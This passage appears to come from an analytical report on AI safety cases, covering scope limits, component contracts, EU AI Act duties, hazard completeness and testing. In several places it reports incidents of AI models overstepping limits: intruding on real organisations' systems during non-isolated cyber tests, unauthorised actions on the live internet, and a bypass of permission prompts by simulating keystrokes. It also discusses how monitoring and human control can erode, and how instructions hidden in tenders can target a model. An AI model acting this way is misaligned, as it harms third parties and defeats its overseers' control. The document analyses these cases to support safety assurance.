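Limits on access are the easiest substitute to enforce, because the developer runs the servers and can close an account. In the example scope, anyone with a free account can use the model, so the limit excludes very few people. A developer that served only vetted customers would exclude more, but it still wouldn't know what those customers would ask for.

Developers can use usage policies and excluded uses to narrow an open-ended scope. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a scope might exclude medical diagnosis, for example. This is harder to enforce than restricting a self-driving car to motorways, because the car can detect its location, while a model usually has only the text to go on and a user can present a rash as a detail in a novel. Buhl and colleagues note that the developer may need to explain how it will prevent excluded uses. This should be a firm requirement,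 since an unenforced exclusion removes a harm from the safety case without preventing it. Stating the policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, is not enough. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* points out that a system prompt is neither a permission boundary nor proof that something cannot happen. Enforcement is harder still against users who deliberately try to evade it.

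An expiry date on a safety case, such as two years after release, limits how far actual use can drift from the use the developer assessed, and it obliges someone to review the case again. But risk can rise well before that date, for example if a new tool makes the model much more capable in the first week. An expiry date is therefore useful as a backstop, alongside a duty to update the case when something important changes.

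Capability margins, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, are meant to cover such changes. The sketch sets its allowance for additional training at "over 10%" of the computing power used in the original training run. Read literally, that is a minimum with no maximum. Buhl and colleagues presumably meant a maximum, and a real scope would need one, because otherwise no amount of further training would require the developer to write a new case.

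A margin is the most promising of these substitutes because it covers changes that the developer does not control, but its size is hard to choose. The 36-point gap that 虎嗅网 reported came from a change in memory management, without further training. A developer that had tested only the weaker arrangement and added a modest margin might have exceeded it on the day of release. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure the ability to cause harm, so the gap on dangerous tasks could be smaller or larger. Even so, it would be sensible to start the margin from the best known set-up and to repeat the tests as new tools appear, because otherwise nobody would notice when the margin had run out.

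The last substitute is a bound on harm that holds for any use. If the chance of harm is low enough in every possible condition, the developer does not need to know how often each condition occurs. Buhl and colleagues' example target of one in ten million a year has this form because it is not tied to any use.

Such a bound has to be extremely tight. Suppose people have a billion conversations with the model in a year, and each carries a small chance of catastrophe. To meet the target, that chance has to average no more than about one in ten quadrillion (10^16), which is far too small to measure by testing conversations. So the developer needs an argument that covers all the conversations together. An inability argument does this if the model is weak enough.

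A mathematical guarantee might support a safety case for more capable models, but it would also depend on assumptions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a proof by Bengio and colleagues that bounds the probability of harm. The proof assumes that the system's set of theories about the world includes one that is correct in the details relevant to harm. For a system in open-ended use, checking this assumption means checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem. The proof also needs a yes-or-no definition of harm that works under every theory, and supplying one for natural language remains an open problem.

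A bound on harm can therefore replace the list of uses while a model is too weak to do the harm. Nobody yet has such a bound for a more capable model, so the developer has to rely on restrictions it can enforce, which brings its position closer to Khlaaf's.

### Test environments that were not isolated

A boundary can also fail when the developer chooses every use itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the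 contractor that had built the tests. Anthropic was running the models without their usual safeguards to measure their abilities, which it says is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

The safety of the tests thus depended on a false assumption about the boundary. The operational design domain was specified about as narrowly as it could be, with one task, one closed network and no outside users, but the models could leave it from the start, and no alarm went off when they did. Anthropic found the three incidents in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after reading OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest dated from April. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic identified in August and disclosed in September. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had by then reached two of the three organisations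 in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Whether a safety case would have caught the mistake depends on which system it covered. A case about the weights would not have mentioned the network. A case about the released product would have relied on safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour, but that it had left off for the tests. Only a case that covered both the model and its test environment would have required someone to show that the environment was isolated, and even that boundary would have excluded the misunderstanding itself, which was between two organisations. Anthropic says one measure that could have helped was checking every route to the internet beforehand. A safety case could have prompted this check by requiring evidence of isolation, but it would have made no difference if it had only listed isolation as an assumption.

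The models also had to work out the boundary themselves, because their instructions did not limit where they could search. One model recognised that the company it was targeting was real but took it to be part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

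In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developer intends. It revised this judgement in September, after further analysis showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the most worrying incident as a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. But the recklessness was in the models themselves, so it was inside all four boundaries, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

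Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which AISI deliberately gave one of the same models internet access during its own cybersecurity tests, again without the usual safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. To make that test safe, AISI would have needed both a correct description of the network and either good reason to believe that the model would keep to its task or a control that stopped it when it did not.

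## Assuring a component before its use is known, and dividing the duties

Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, have to finish a model before knowing which products it will go into. Chip makers have the same problem when they sell one chip to many carmakers. The car industry lets them assure the chip anyway, provided they write down what they assume about the car. If this worked for AI, a developer could write its share of a safety case without a list of uses, and whoever built the product would write the rest.

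### How the car industry does it

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The standard's guideline volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2012), gives an airbag as an example. One hazard is that the airbag fires without a crash, so the safety goal is that it fires only in a crash that requires it. A carmaker can achieve this with two independent acceleration sensors and two independent firing circuits, so that the airbag fires only if both circuits close.

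Suppose a company makes a control chip for one of those circuits but doesn't yet have a customer.

1. The company assumes a use and a set of safety requirements. Normally the carmaker would analyse the hazards and hand down the requirements. Here the chip maker writes them itself, for example that the chip must not send a firing signal unless its sensor reports a crash. It also assumes what will surround the chip, including the second circuit.
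2. It designs and tests the chip against those requirements as if a customer had set them.
3. It publishes the assumptions in a safety manual. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* describes two documents that go with the manual: an analysis of how the part can fail and how this affects other systems, and a report on which company does what.
4. The carmaker checks each assumption against the real car. According to the standard, as *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes it, such a part is for use where "the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration".
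5. If an assumption is false, the carmaker analyses the impact and closes the gap. It might add a safeguard to the car or ask for a different chip.

Step 4 matters most because in a car with only one firing circuit, a single faulty signal could set off the airbag. The chip maker's evidence would not rule this out, however good the chip is.

A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers parts that can cause harm while working as designed, such as a camera that loses the lane markings in low sun. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the supplier then also has to document what the part does badly and which conditions trigger this. This is closer to the case of a language model, which has not broken down when it misreads a symptom.

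Even for car parts, the method is harder than the five steps suggest. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a flat electric motor on which one of them advised. The motor's only function is to turn something, but a carmaker might fit one to each wheel, one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, one to each rear wheel, or just one to the rear axle. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which the paper reports was more complex than analysing one actual design.

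### Contracts between modules

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, observe that ISO 26262 says what information an integrator needs but gives no guidance on capturing and checking the assumptions systematically. They propose writing them as contracts. A contract is a pair:

C = ⟨A, G⟩, meaning that if the surroundings satisfy the assumption A, the component guarantees G.

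Two components fit together if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the other. Suppose a chip works correctly on a supply of 4.5 to 5.5 volts. A power unit that guarantees 4.8 to 5.2 volts satisfies the assumption, and one that guarantees 4.0 to 5.2 does not. An engineer can check this from the two contracts without knowing how either part works inside.

Some guarantees hold only in certain settings. In Šljivo and colleagues' example, two construction machines use the same software component to move a lifting arm to a preset position. The accuracy of such software may depend on the machine's physical properties. They therefore separate strong contracts, which must hold in every setting the component is meant for, from weak contracts, which hold only for particular configurations. They also accept that engineers will have to state some assumptions informally, because formalising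 everything isn't practical.

A modular safety case joins separate arguments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate modules for the whole system, for a model trained for one purpose and for a general-purpose model underneath it. Different organisations could write different modules, and a reviewer would then concentrate on how the modules fit together. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends checking this by asking whether the manufacturer has considered how people will use the product, and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will build the supplier's part into it.

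### A triage tool in a hospital

Suppose a software company builds a triage tool on a foundation model. The tool reads a nurse's notes on a patient arriving at an emergency department and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The main hazard is that the tool rates a heart attack as minor and the patient waits for hours.

The model's developer might guarantee, on three assumptions, that the model will rate no more than one urgent patient in a thousand as non-urgent.

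| Assumption | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. A nurse reviews each suggestion and can change it before it affects the queue | Mostly, by observing shifts and counting changes |
| 2. The notes are in English and no longer than 2,000 words | Yes, software can check every note |
| 3. The notes are similar enough to the developer's test cases for the error rate to carry over | Only in part |

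For the first assumption, the hospital can easily check whether nurses follow the procedure, but it is harder to check whether they are paying attention. A nurse who accepts every suggestion without thinking leaves the same record as one who considers each suggestion and agrees because the tool is good. The hospital could distinguish the two by including some deliberately wrong suggestions in a training exercise.

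The guarantee depends mainly on the third. The hospital doesn't have the developer's test cases, and nobody knows which differences matter, though local abbreviations or the patients' ages might. The hospital could instead run the tool on its own past cases, but it would need about 3,000 urgent ones with no misses to be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below one in a thousand. The hospital would then be producing the evidence itself, and the developer's guarantee would add little.

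### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer is unlikely to offer such a guarantee, because a general-purpose model has no functional specification. The chip maker can define a failure as the chip sending a signal it should not, but the developer of a general-purpose model did not build it to do triage and has no agreed description of correct triage to test it against.

McDermid and colleagues compare "upstream" safety work, in which AI developers test what a model can do in general, with "downstream" work, in which engineers look for hazards in one setting. The results are hard to compare. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas in upstream tests, attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed in tens of per cent of cases. They note that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context, even though it seems far too high. For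 example, a triage tool that only nurses can use might face very few such attempts.

To link the two, they suggest that upstream work should produce "deviation classes", general ways in which models go wrong, which downstream engineers would interpret in their own setting. One is distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, an engineer would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

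The method they want to adapt is HAZOP, in which engineers go through a list of prompts and ask of each whether it could happen and what harm would follow. For the triage tool, the prompts they list might lead to these hazards:

- Omission: the tool ignores a mention of chest pain.
- Commission: it adds a symptom that the nurse never recorded.
- Too much: it marks so many patients as urgent that nurses stop paying attention.
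- Other than: it gives a rating based on another patient's notes.

Information about how often and when a model deviates, for example by omitting something, looks like the most useful thing a developer could supply. The maker of a triage tool knows what harm an omission would do in an emergency department, but not how often the model omits things, or when. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. They point out that "deviation" works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for an engineer to say what the system is deviating from. The developer of a general model lacks that baseline, so the tool's maker has to provide it by writing a specification for triage.

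A second difficulty is that the model's behaviour changes with the prompt. Šljivo and colleagues can write a weak contract for each configuration of the lifting arm because there are few configurations. A prompt is also a kind of configuration, but a developer cannot write a contract for each one because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. The tool's maker can narrow the range by fixing the instructions and testing the model with them, but the prompt also includes the nurse's notes, which are different for every patient.

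The model may also change after the hospital has tested it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it at any time, whereas a chip stays the same after the carmaker buys it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a vendor of recruitment software that replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Under EU law, whether this requires a new assessment depends largely on whether the original one anticipated such a change. Model changes are the easiest of the difficulties to fix. The developer can keep old versions available for a stated period and announce changes in advance, so that the tool's maker has time to repeat its tests. Without such a commitment, everyone downstream can rely on evidence about the model only until the developer changes it.

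Hazards that arise only when components are combined are harder to deal with. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System B uses the estimate when it advises on anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set alarms on the ward, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients. System D allocates beds based partly on C's output. The vendor of A then releases a routine update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. This changes what a given risk score means, so B and C may now be receiving inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. As a result, C may miss a patient who is getting worse, even though C itself has not changed.

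In principle, a contract could prevent this. If C's vendor stated the assumption that A's scores keep the same meaning, A's vendor would see that the update violated it. But someone has to think to write the assumption down, and the update would still satisfy a contract that required only "a score from 0 to 100". Anthropic and its contractor left a similar gap when neither made sure that the other had isolated the cybersecurity tests.

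Components may also fail together. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, and that this may also be true when developers adapt one underlying model both to do a task and to check it. If the hospital bought a second AI tool to catch the first one's mistakes and both ran on the same foundation model, the two tools might miss the same heart attack. Neither vendor could tell from its own module that the tools shared a model, and the hospital could tell only if both vendors disclosed which model they used.

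The method therefore carries over better to the triage tool than to the underlying model. The tool has a specification, a fixed set of instructions and a known kind of user, so its maker can state assumptions that a hospital can check. The model's developer can offer only a stable version, a description of known weaknesses, and evidence that the model lacks behaviours that would be unacceptable anywhere, such as undermining human oversight. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues propose a similar division, in which developers rule out such behaviours with high confidence and someone assesses safety risk as soon as the setting is known.

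### Who owes which part

A sensible rule is that each party argues for the safety of what it controls. The European Union's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain in roughly this way, though it does not require a safety case for the triage tool.

| Party | Part of the case it can best support | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | General tests, known weaknesses, changes between versions | Document the model for companies that build on it |
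| Maker of the tool | Specification, instructions to the model, hazards in use, tests of the whole tool | Show that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems |
| Hospital | Staffing, quality of the notes, monitoring | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent oversight, suspend use if a risk appears |
| Downstream modifier | Everything that its change may have affected | Depends on the size and purpose of the change |

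The Act calls the party with the main duties the provider, and an organisation that uses a system the deployer. It classes some uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for such uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The duties of model developers are already in force.

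Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amended text, shows three ways a deployer can become a provider under Article 25. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the hospital built its own triage tool from a general-purpose assistant, it would fall under the third case and have all the duties that the tool's maker would have had.

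The line is less clear if the hospital only gives its staff a general assistant and some nurses start using it to summarise notes before deciding which patients go first. Schnurr discusses similar cases in recruitment and teaching, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers. Schnurr also notes that these systems usually have no initial assessment against which to measure a change, so lawyers lack a baseline for the same reason that engineers do.

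A different test applies to a company that modifies the model itself, for example by training it further on medical notes. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and its *General FAQ*, the company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

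Few modifiers will come near this threshold. Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A company then trains the model on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of triage notes. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/170,000 of the threshold. The training could still change how the model rates chest pain, since that is its purpose.

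The criterion may be reasonable for deciding who must publish a summary of training data, but it is a poor guide to when a safety case needs new evidence. New evidence should be required whenever a change could make any claim or assumption in the case false, and a small amount of training can do that. The gap matters less if the company that modifies the model also sells the triage tool, because that company is responsible for the whole tool. If it sells the modified model to another company that makes the tool, its main duty under Article 25 is to agree in writing with that company on the information, technical access and help it will provide. Companies that modify downloaded models raise further problems of control.

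### When knowledge and control are in different hands

The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model failed in tests. The tool's maker controls the instructions, and the hospital manages the nurses and the queue. None of them can write the whole safety argument alone. If only the developer knows about a weakness, the others cannot find that defeater in their own documents.

The AI Act mostly deals with this by requiring providers to share what they know. When another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must cooperate with it. The July 2026 amendment specifies that this includes, where relevant, telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and giving it technical access for testing. This is similar to the safety manual in the car industry, but the integrator can also test the component for itself, which is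 useful.

However, the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026 gives providers another reason to do so. According to Mayer Brown, a system will count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. A developer can therefore avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to cooperate by excluding high-risk uses in its documents. Hospitals may build triage tools on the system anyway, and they would then have less information than if the developer had accepted the use. The developer of the underlying model would still owe its general documentation. Article 25 also still calls for a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a developer whose terms forbid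 the use has little reason to sign one.

The tool's provider and the model's developer also need to hear from the hospital when something goes wrong. Under Article 26, a hospital that sees a serious incident must immediately inform the tool's provider and then the authorities. The article does not require anyone to tell the model's developer, who may be the only party able to correct the cause and warn the providers of other tools built on the same model. The tool's provider would be wise to include incident reporting in its contract with the developer.

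Regulators face the same split. McDermid and colleagues point out that a shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the capacity to deal with AI risks outside shipping, and suggest that national AI regulators could share their knowledge with it. EU law partly provides for this by letting a national authority ask the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose models, to request a developer's technical documentation on its behalf. An authority that supervises hospitals could then see information that a hospital cannot, though it would still need staff who understood that information.

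If the party in control does not get the knowledge it needs, it can design the system to require less of that knowledge. The hospital could let the tool raise the urgency a nurse has set but never lower it. The safety case would then no longer depend on the third assumption in the same way, because a heart attack the tool missed would keep the nurse's rating. The hospital would still have to show that nurses did not become less careful because they expected the tool to catch their mistakes, and that the tool did not raise so many ratings that other urgent patients waited longer. It can measure both from its own records, without the developer's help.

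## Claiming that every hazard has been found

Suppose the maker of the hospital triage tool goes through the HAZOP prompts, finds four hazards and controls each of them. To conclude that the tool is safe, it must also show that there is no other serious hazard. Safety engineers call this a completeness claim, meaning a claim that someone has identified every relevant hazard, or every relevant case of something else. Any safety case that argues hazard by hazard depends on a completeness claim, even if its author doesn't write it down.

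### The missing premise

The argument from a list of hazards runs as follows.

1. The list contains the hazards H₁ to Hₙ.
2. The developer has adequately controlled every hazard on the list.
3. Every hazard that could cause serious harm is on the list. (This is the premise that authors tend to leave out.)
4. Therefore, the developer has adequately controlled every hazard that could cause serious harm.

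The conclusion does not follow without step 3, however good the evidence for step 2 is. In the train door case, this step was Claim 4, that there was no other way to end up with an open door on a moving train.

The same gap appears when engineers work with probabilities:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm from H₁) + … + P(harm from Hₙ) + P(harm from anything else)

Controls reduce the risk from listed hazards, while the completeness claim concerns the risk from all other hazards. Buhl and colleagues give an example target of a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. A developer that had eliminated every listed hazard would still need reason to believe that the combined risk from all others was below that figure, and tests of the listed hazards do not provide one.

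An author can make a list of hazards complete by definition, but this doesn't identify the unknown ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the cyber template that Feakins and colleagues criticised. The template divides cyber risk into help with conventional attacks and the risk of novel ones. Every attack is one or the other, so the division leaves nothing out. But the second branch contains all the unknown hazards, and nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has invented.

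### How engineers justify the list

Engineers have several ways to support the claim that they have found every hazard in a bounded system. They apply guide words such as "omission" to each step of a process, or ask how each component could fail. They consult accident records, which include hazards that nobody predicted. They can also map the control structure (who gives which commands and receives what feedback) and ask how each command could become unsafe.

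*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that such methods succeed because engineered systems are predictable. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of their models' capabilities only after training, and some only after release.

This problem affects guide words most, because analysts use them to find ways a system might deviate from its specification, and a general-purpose model has no specification. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) adds that HAZOP does not assume an adversary, and that methods which trace accidents to failed components miss harm caused by interactions between working components.

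Records of AI accidents are also sparse. Cybersecurity has decades of threat intelligence and a standard catalogue of attack techniques, but Carlucci and colleagues note that there have been no catastrophic losses of control over AI from which to estimate a rate. A longer record would only partly help, because an ability that first appears in a larger model cannot have caused accidents in smaller ones.

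Analysis of the control structure works better because it covers the organisation as well as the model, but the analyst must still know what the model can do. Carlucci and colleagues cite a system card, Anthropic's published account of its model Claude Mythos Preview, that describes a way to bypass permission prompts by simulating keystrokes. A diagram in which a person approves each command would not show this bypass.

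### Stating the claim and attacking it

Barrett and colleagues' remedy is to make completeness claims explicit and have people search for defeaters. They use Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method of building an argument, trying to defeat it, and then assessing any remaining doubts.

Every step that divides a claim into parts needs a side-claim explaining why the parts are enough. In one hypothetical example, a developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The total is seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the case has to state that assumption, and a reviewer can then ask about delays. Similarly, a claim that a list of hazards is complete gives reviewers something to challenge, and one serious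 omission is enough to defeat the claim.

The developer's own staff are poorly placed to find that omission, since they want the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people from elsewhere in the company challenge the argument first, and then outsiders. They mention an external review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. Their checklist also includes a question about "unknown unknowns", but the example response is to acknowledge the limits of the evidence and plan to monitor for surprises.

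Quantifying confidence in the claim is harder. Barrett and colleagues assign illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% to the seven components of the shutdown argument. If the components are independent, multiplying these gives about 17% confidence in the whole argument. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component, gives zero. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.3% confidence. The shutdown argument is also only a fragment of a full safety case.

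A developer also gets a higher confidence score by leaving out its completeness claim than by stating it, because each uncertain claim lowers the total. Assurance 2.0 partly guards against this by requiring a sound argument before anyone calculates confidence. A reviewer who applied that rule strictly would refuse to look at a score until every list had its completeness claim.

To estimate probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which played experts from 40 fields and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel's estimate for the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring was 71%, and results varied little across ten runs. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, and a completeness claim fails if something has been overlooked.

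### Discovering hazards as they appear

Lee and colleagues call full enumeration of hazards infeasible for AI and propose a pattern called discovery-driven evaluation. Its top-level claim is that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. Three arguments support it:

- Controls such as isolation, access limits and rate limits are in force.
- For each hazard found so far, such as a model revealing its hidden instructions, the developer has explained the cause and applied a fix.
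- Tests after the fix show, with statistical confidence, that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

The search continues after release, and its results can trigger changes to the case.

This replaces step 3 with the premise that the developer will find and fix any hazard it missed before that hazard does serious harm. The premise is reasonable for hazards that occur often and do little damage each time, since early cases serve as warnings. It does not hold for a hazard whose first occurrence is a catastrophe.

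This claim also depends on how quickly developers notice problems. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its models' intrusions into real organisations. Monitoring in operation is the most important part of the pattern, but the literature has studied it least. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked safety claims to such monitoring.

The pattern still relies partly on completeness, since Lee and colleagues want evidence of "completeness of evaluation coverage", although tests can only sample a model's possible behaviour. Their case study does not test the pattern. It concerns a government tool for scoring tenders, and they argue that a human reviewer working with AI is no worse than two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with AI and 3.0% without. But a bidder might hide instructions to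 the model in a tender, which is not a hazard for two human reviewers. The comparison would reveal this hazard only if somebody had thought to include such a tender.

### Working back from losses

Carlucci and colleagues start from the outcomes a company wants to avoid. They study a generic AI developer whose coding agent can change the company's own software, and ask how people could lose the ability to restrain, check, reverse or stop those changes in time. They draw on safety frameworks, risk reports, legislation and other public documents, and assume that monitoring, code review and other safeguards are already in place. They then apply three methods.

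| Method | What the analysts do | Main finding | What outsiders cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early concept analysis (STECA) | Check whether published policies describe complete control loops | Four control actions have no named owner, including pausing or restricting a model | Whether an owner exists inside the company |
| Process analysis (STPA) | Work from losses to hazards, then ask how each command could be unsafe | An order to stop the agent may come after the damage | How the company's real controls work in detail |
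| Functional resonance analysis (FRAM) | Trace how ordinary variation in linked activities could combine | Safeguards can weaken together although none has failed | Whether this is happening, and how badly |

The first method revealed about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the published documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues treat each unknown as a specific item for developers to disclose, and do not infer that companies have nobody who can reduce deployment.

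The third method produced four patterns. In one, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and the number of code changes grows while review rules stay the same. In another, the company installs a more capable model but keeps monitors calibrated for the old one. Reviewers may also gradually come to judge the agent's later work against its own earlier code. Finally, reviewers may read the agent's explanation of a change before the change itself, and then look for confirmation of the explanation.

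Public information was more useful than Carlucci and colleagues had expected. It was enough to build a plausible control structure and identify hazards, but not to confirm that any pattern occurs or to rank the hazards by likelihood and severity. The lack of information is most serious for functional resonance analysis, which is meant for observing how people actually work, because public documents describe how they are supposed to work.

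Process analysis comes closest to a systematic claim of completeness. For each of seven commands, such as stopping the agent or changing its permissions, the analysts asked what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it when they should not, if it came at the wrong time, and if it ended too soon or lasted too long. That makes 28 questions, and a reviewer can check that the analysts considered all of them. The analysts then used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios, which they reduced to about 30 types.

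The result is complete only relative to the diagram, which shows a single coding agent. None of the 28 questions is therefore directly about copies of an agent sharing their discoveries, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 incident. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would draw a different structure, and they describe their scenarios and patterns as candidates, not a complete list.

### Failures nobody thought to list

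On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not accounted for. *The Moonrise Problem* (Wentworth, 2025) takes the story from an essay by Brian Cantwell Smith on the limits of proving software correct. Such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Engineers who forget the moon when they write the program will also forget it when they write the specification or create artificial training data.

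The same reasoning applies to completeness claims, although Wentworth does not discuss them. If the people who wrote the list of hazards also vouch for its completeness, their assurance adds almost no evidence. Outside challengers are more likely to find what is missing because they tend to overlook different things, but they may not think of the moon either. Process analysis does somewhat better, since "the operator receives a misleading signal" covers the moon without naming it. Someone still has to design a control that works against misleading signals of unknown origin.

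Wentworth thinks this is possible in principle. The proposal assumes a future AI system that predicts real-world data well even in unfamiliar conditions. It would internally represent whether a nuclear exchange has begun. Mathematicians would try to prove that this representation tracks a real pattern that any better model would have to reproduce wherever it had predicted correctly so far. They would also try to prove that many different systems, ideally including the human brain, would form the same representation. If the human concept stopped fitting the world, the system could in principle detect this and call a person.

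Nobody has such a proof, and Wentworth offers the list of properties tentatively. The proposal would also replace the completeness claim with an assumption about how well the system predicts, and a safety case would then have to support that assumption. A warning system has only one event to recognise, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model would need to do something similar for every kind of serious harm.

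During the Thule false alarm, the people assessing the threat avoided disaster without knowing that the moon had caused it. They doubted the report of an attack because international tension was fairly low, the radar system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. Those reasons would have applied whatever had caused the alarm.

### Bounding the harm, whatever its cause

A developer might likewise try to limit how much harm can occur without predicting how it would begin. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from each remaining doubt, but nobody can assess a hazard that nobody has imagined. Monitoring for novel hazards leaves further doubts to assess. They therefore suggest placing more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it.

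Their hypothetical cyber case shows what such an argument might look like. The developer can take the model offline within seven days, and a novel attack does no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, so the damage stays below $1 billion. The argument doesn't need a list of attacks, but it has several weak points:

- Attackers try to avoid detection, and some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. Barrett and colleagues record this as a defeater.
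- Executives may hesitate to shut down a profitable product, which is another of their defeaters.
- The evidence for the $1 billion limit is that no past attack did more damage in the seven days after its detection. That leaves out damage before detection, and past attackers did not have the new model.
- Taking the model offline does not remove malicious software that is already spreading.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that their example counts only financial harm. A bound on severity therefore needs its own claim that every kind of harm, rather than every cause, has been listed. This is an improvement, because the list of harms is much shorter and people can check it against what they value without predicting new technology. Carlucci and colleagues needed only six losses, compared with about 250 scenarios. But short lists can have gaps too. Their six are losses to the company, such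 as revenue, reputation and control of its code, with loss of life left to a separate analysis at the level of society.

The bound must also come from barriers that do not fail together. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, discusses the Swiss-cheese model of accidents, in which harm occurs only when the holes in every barrier line up. The model's strength depends on how reliable each barrier is and whether the holes are independent. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in a thousand. If a single cause disables all three one time in fifty, the chance of harm is at least one in fifty, and adding more barriers with the same weakness does not reduce it below that. The drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe is such a cause, because the same policies shape the agent's permissions, the monitoring and the code review.

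A developer can bound the severity of a harm instead of listing its causes when the harm builds up slowly, someone notices it, and the developer can stop or reverse it. An internal coding agent with narrow permissions and reliable backups may meet these conditions, as long as the company does not depend on it too heavily to shut it down. A public model that gives someone usable instructions for a biological weapon does not meet them, because the person still has the instructions after the model is switched off. For that harm, the developer has to show either that the model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards stop every way of asking for it. The second option requires another completeness claim, that the developer has accounted for every way of asking.

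## What testing can and cannot show

A developer that cannot list every hazard can still run its model many times and count the serious failures. Testing may also reveal a hazard that nobody predicted, as long as somebody recognises it. But a developer that has fixed every failure it found will usually report none, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

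Suppose every interaction with a model has the same small probability p of a serious failure, and no interaction affects another. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

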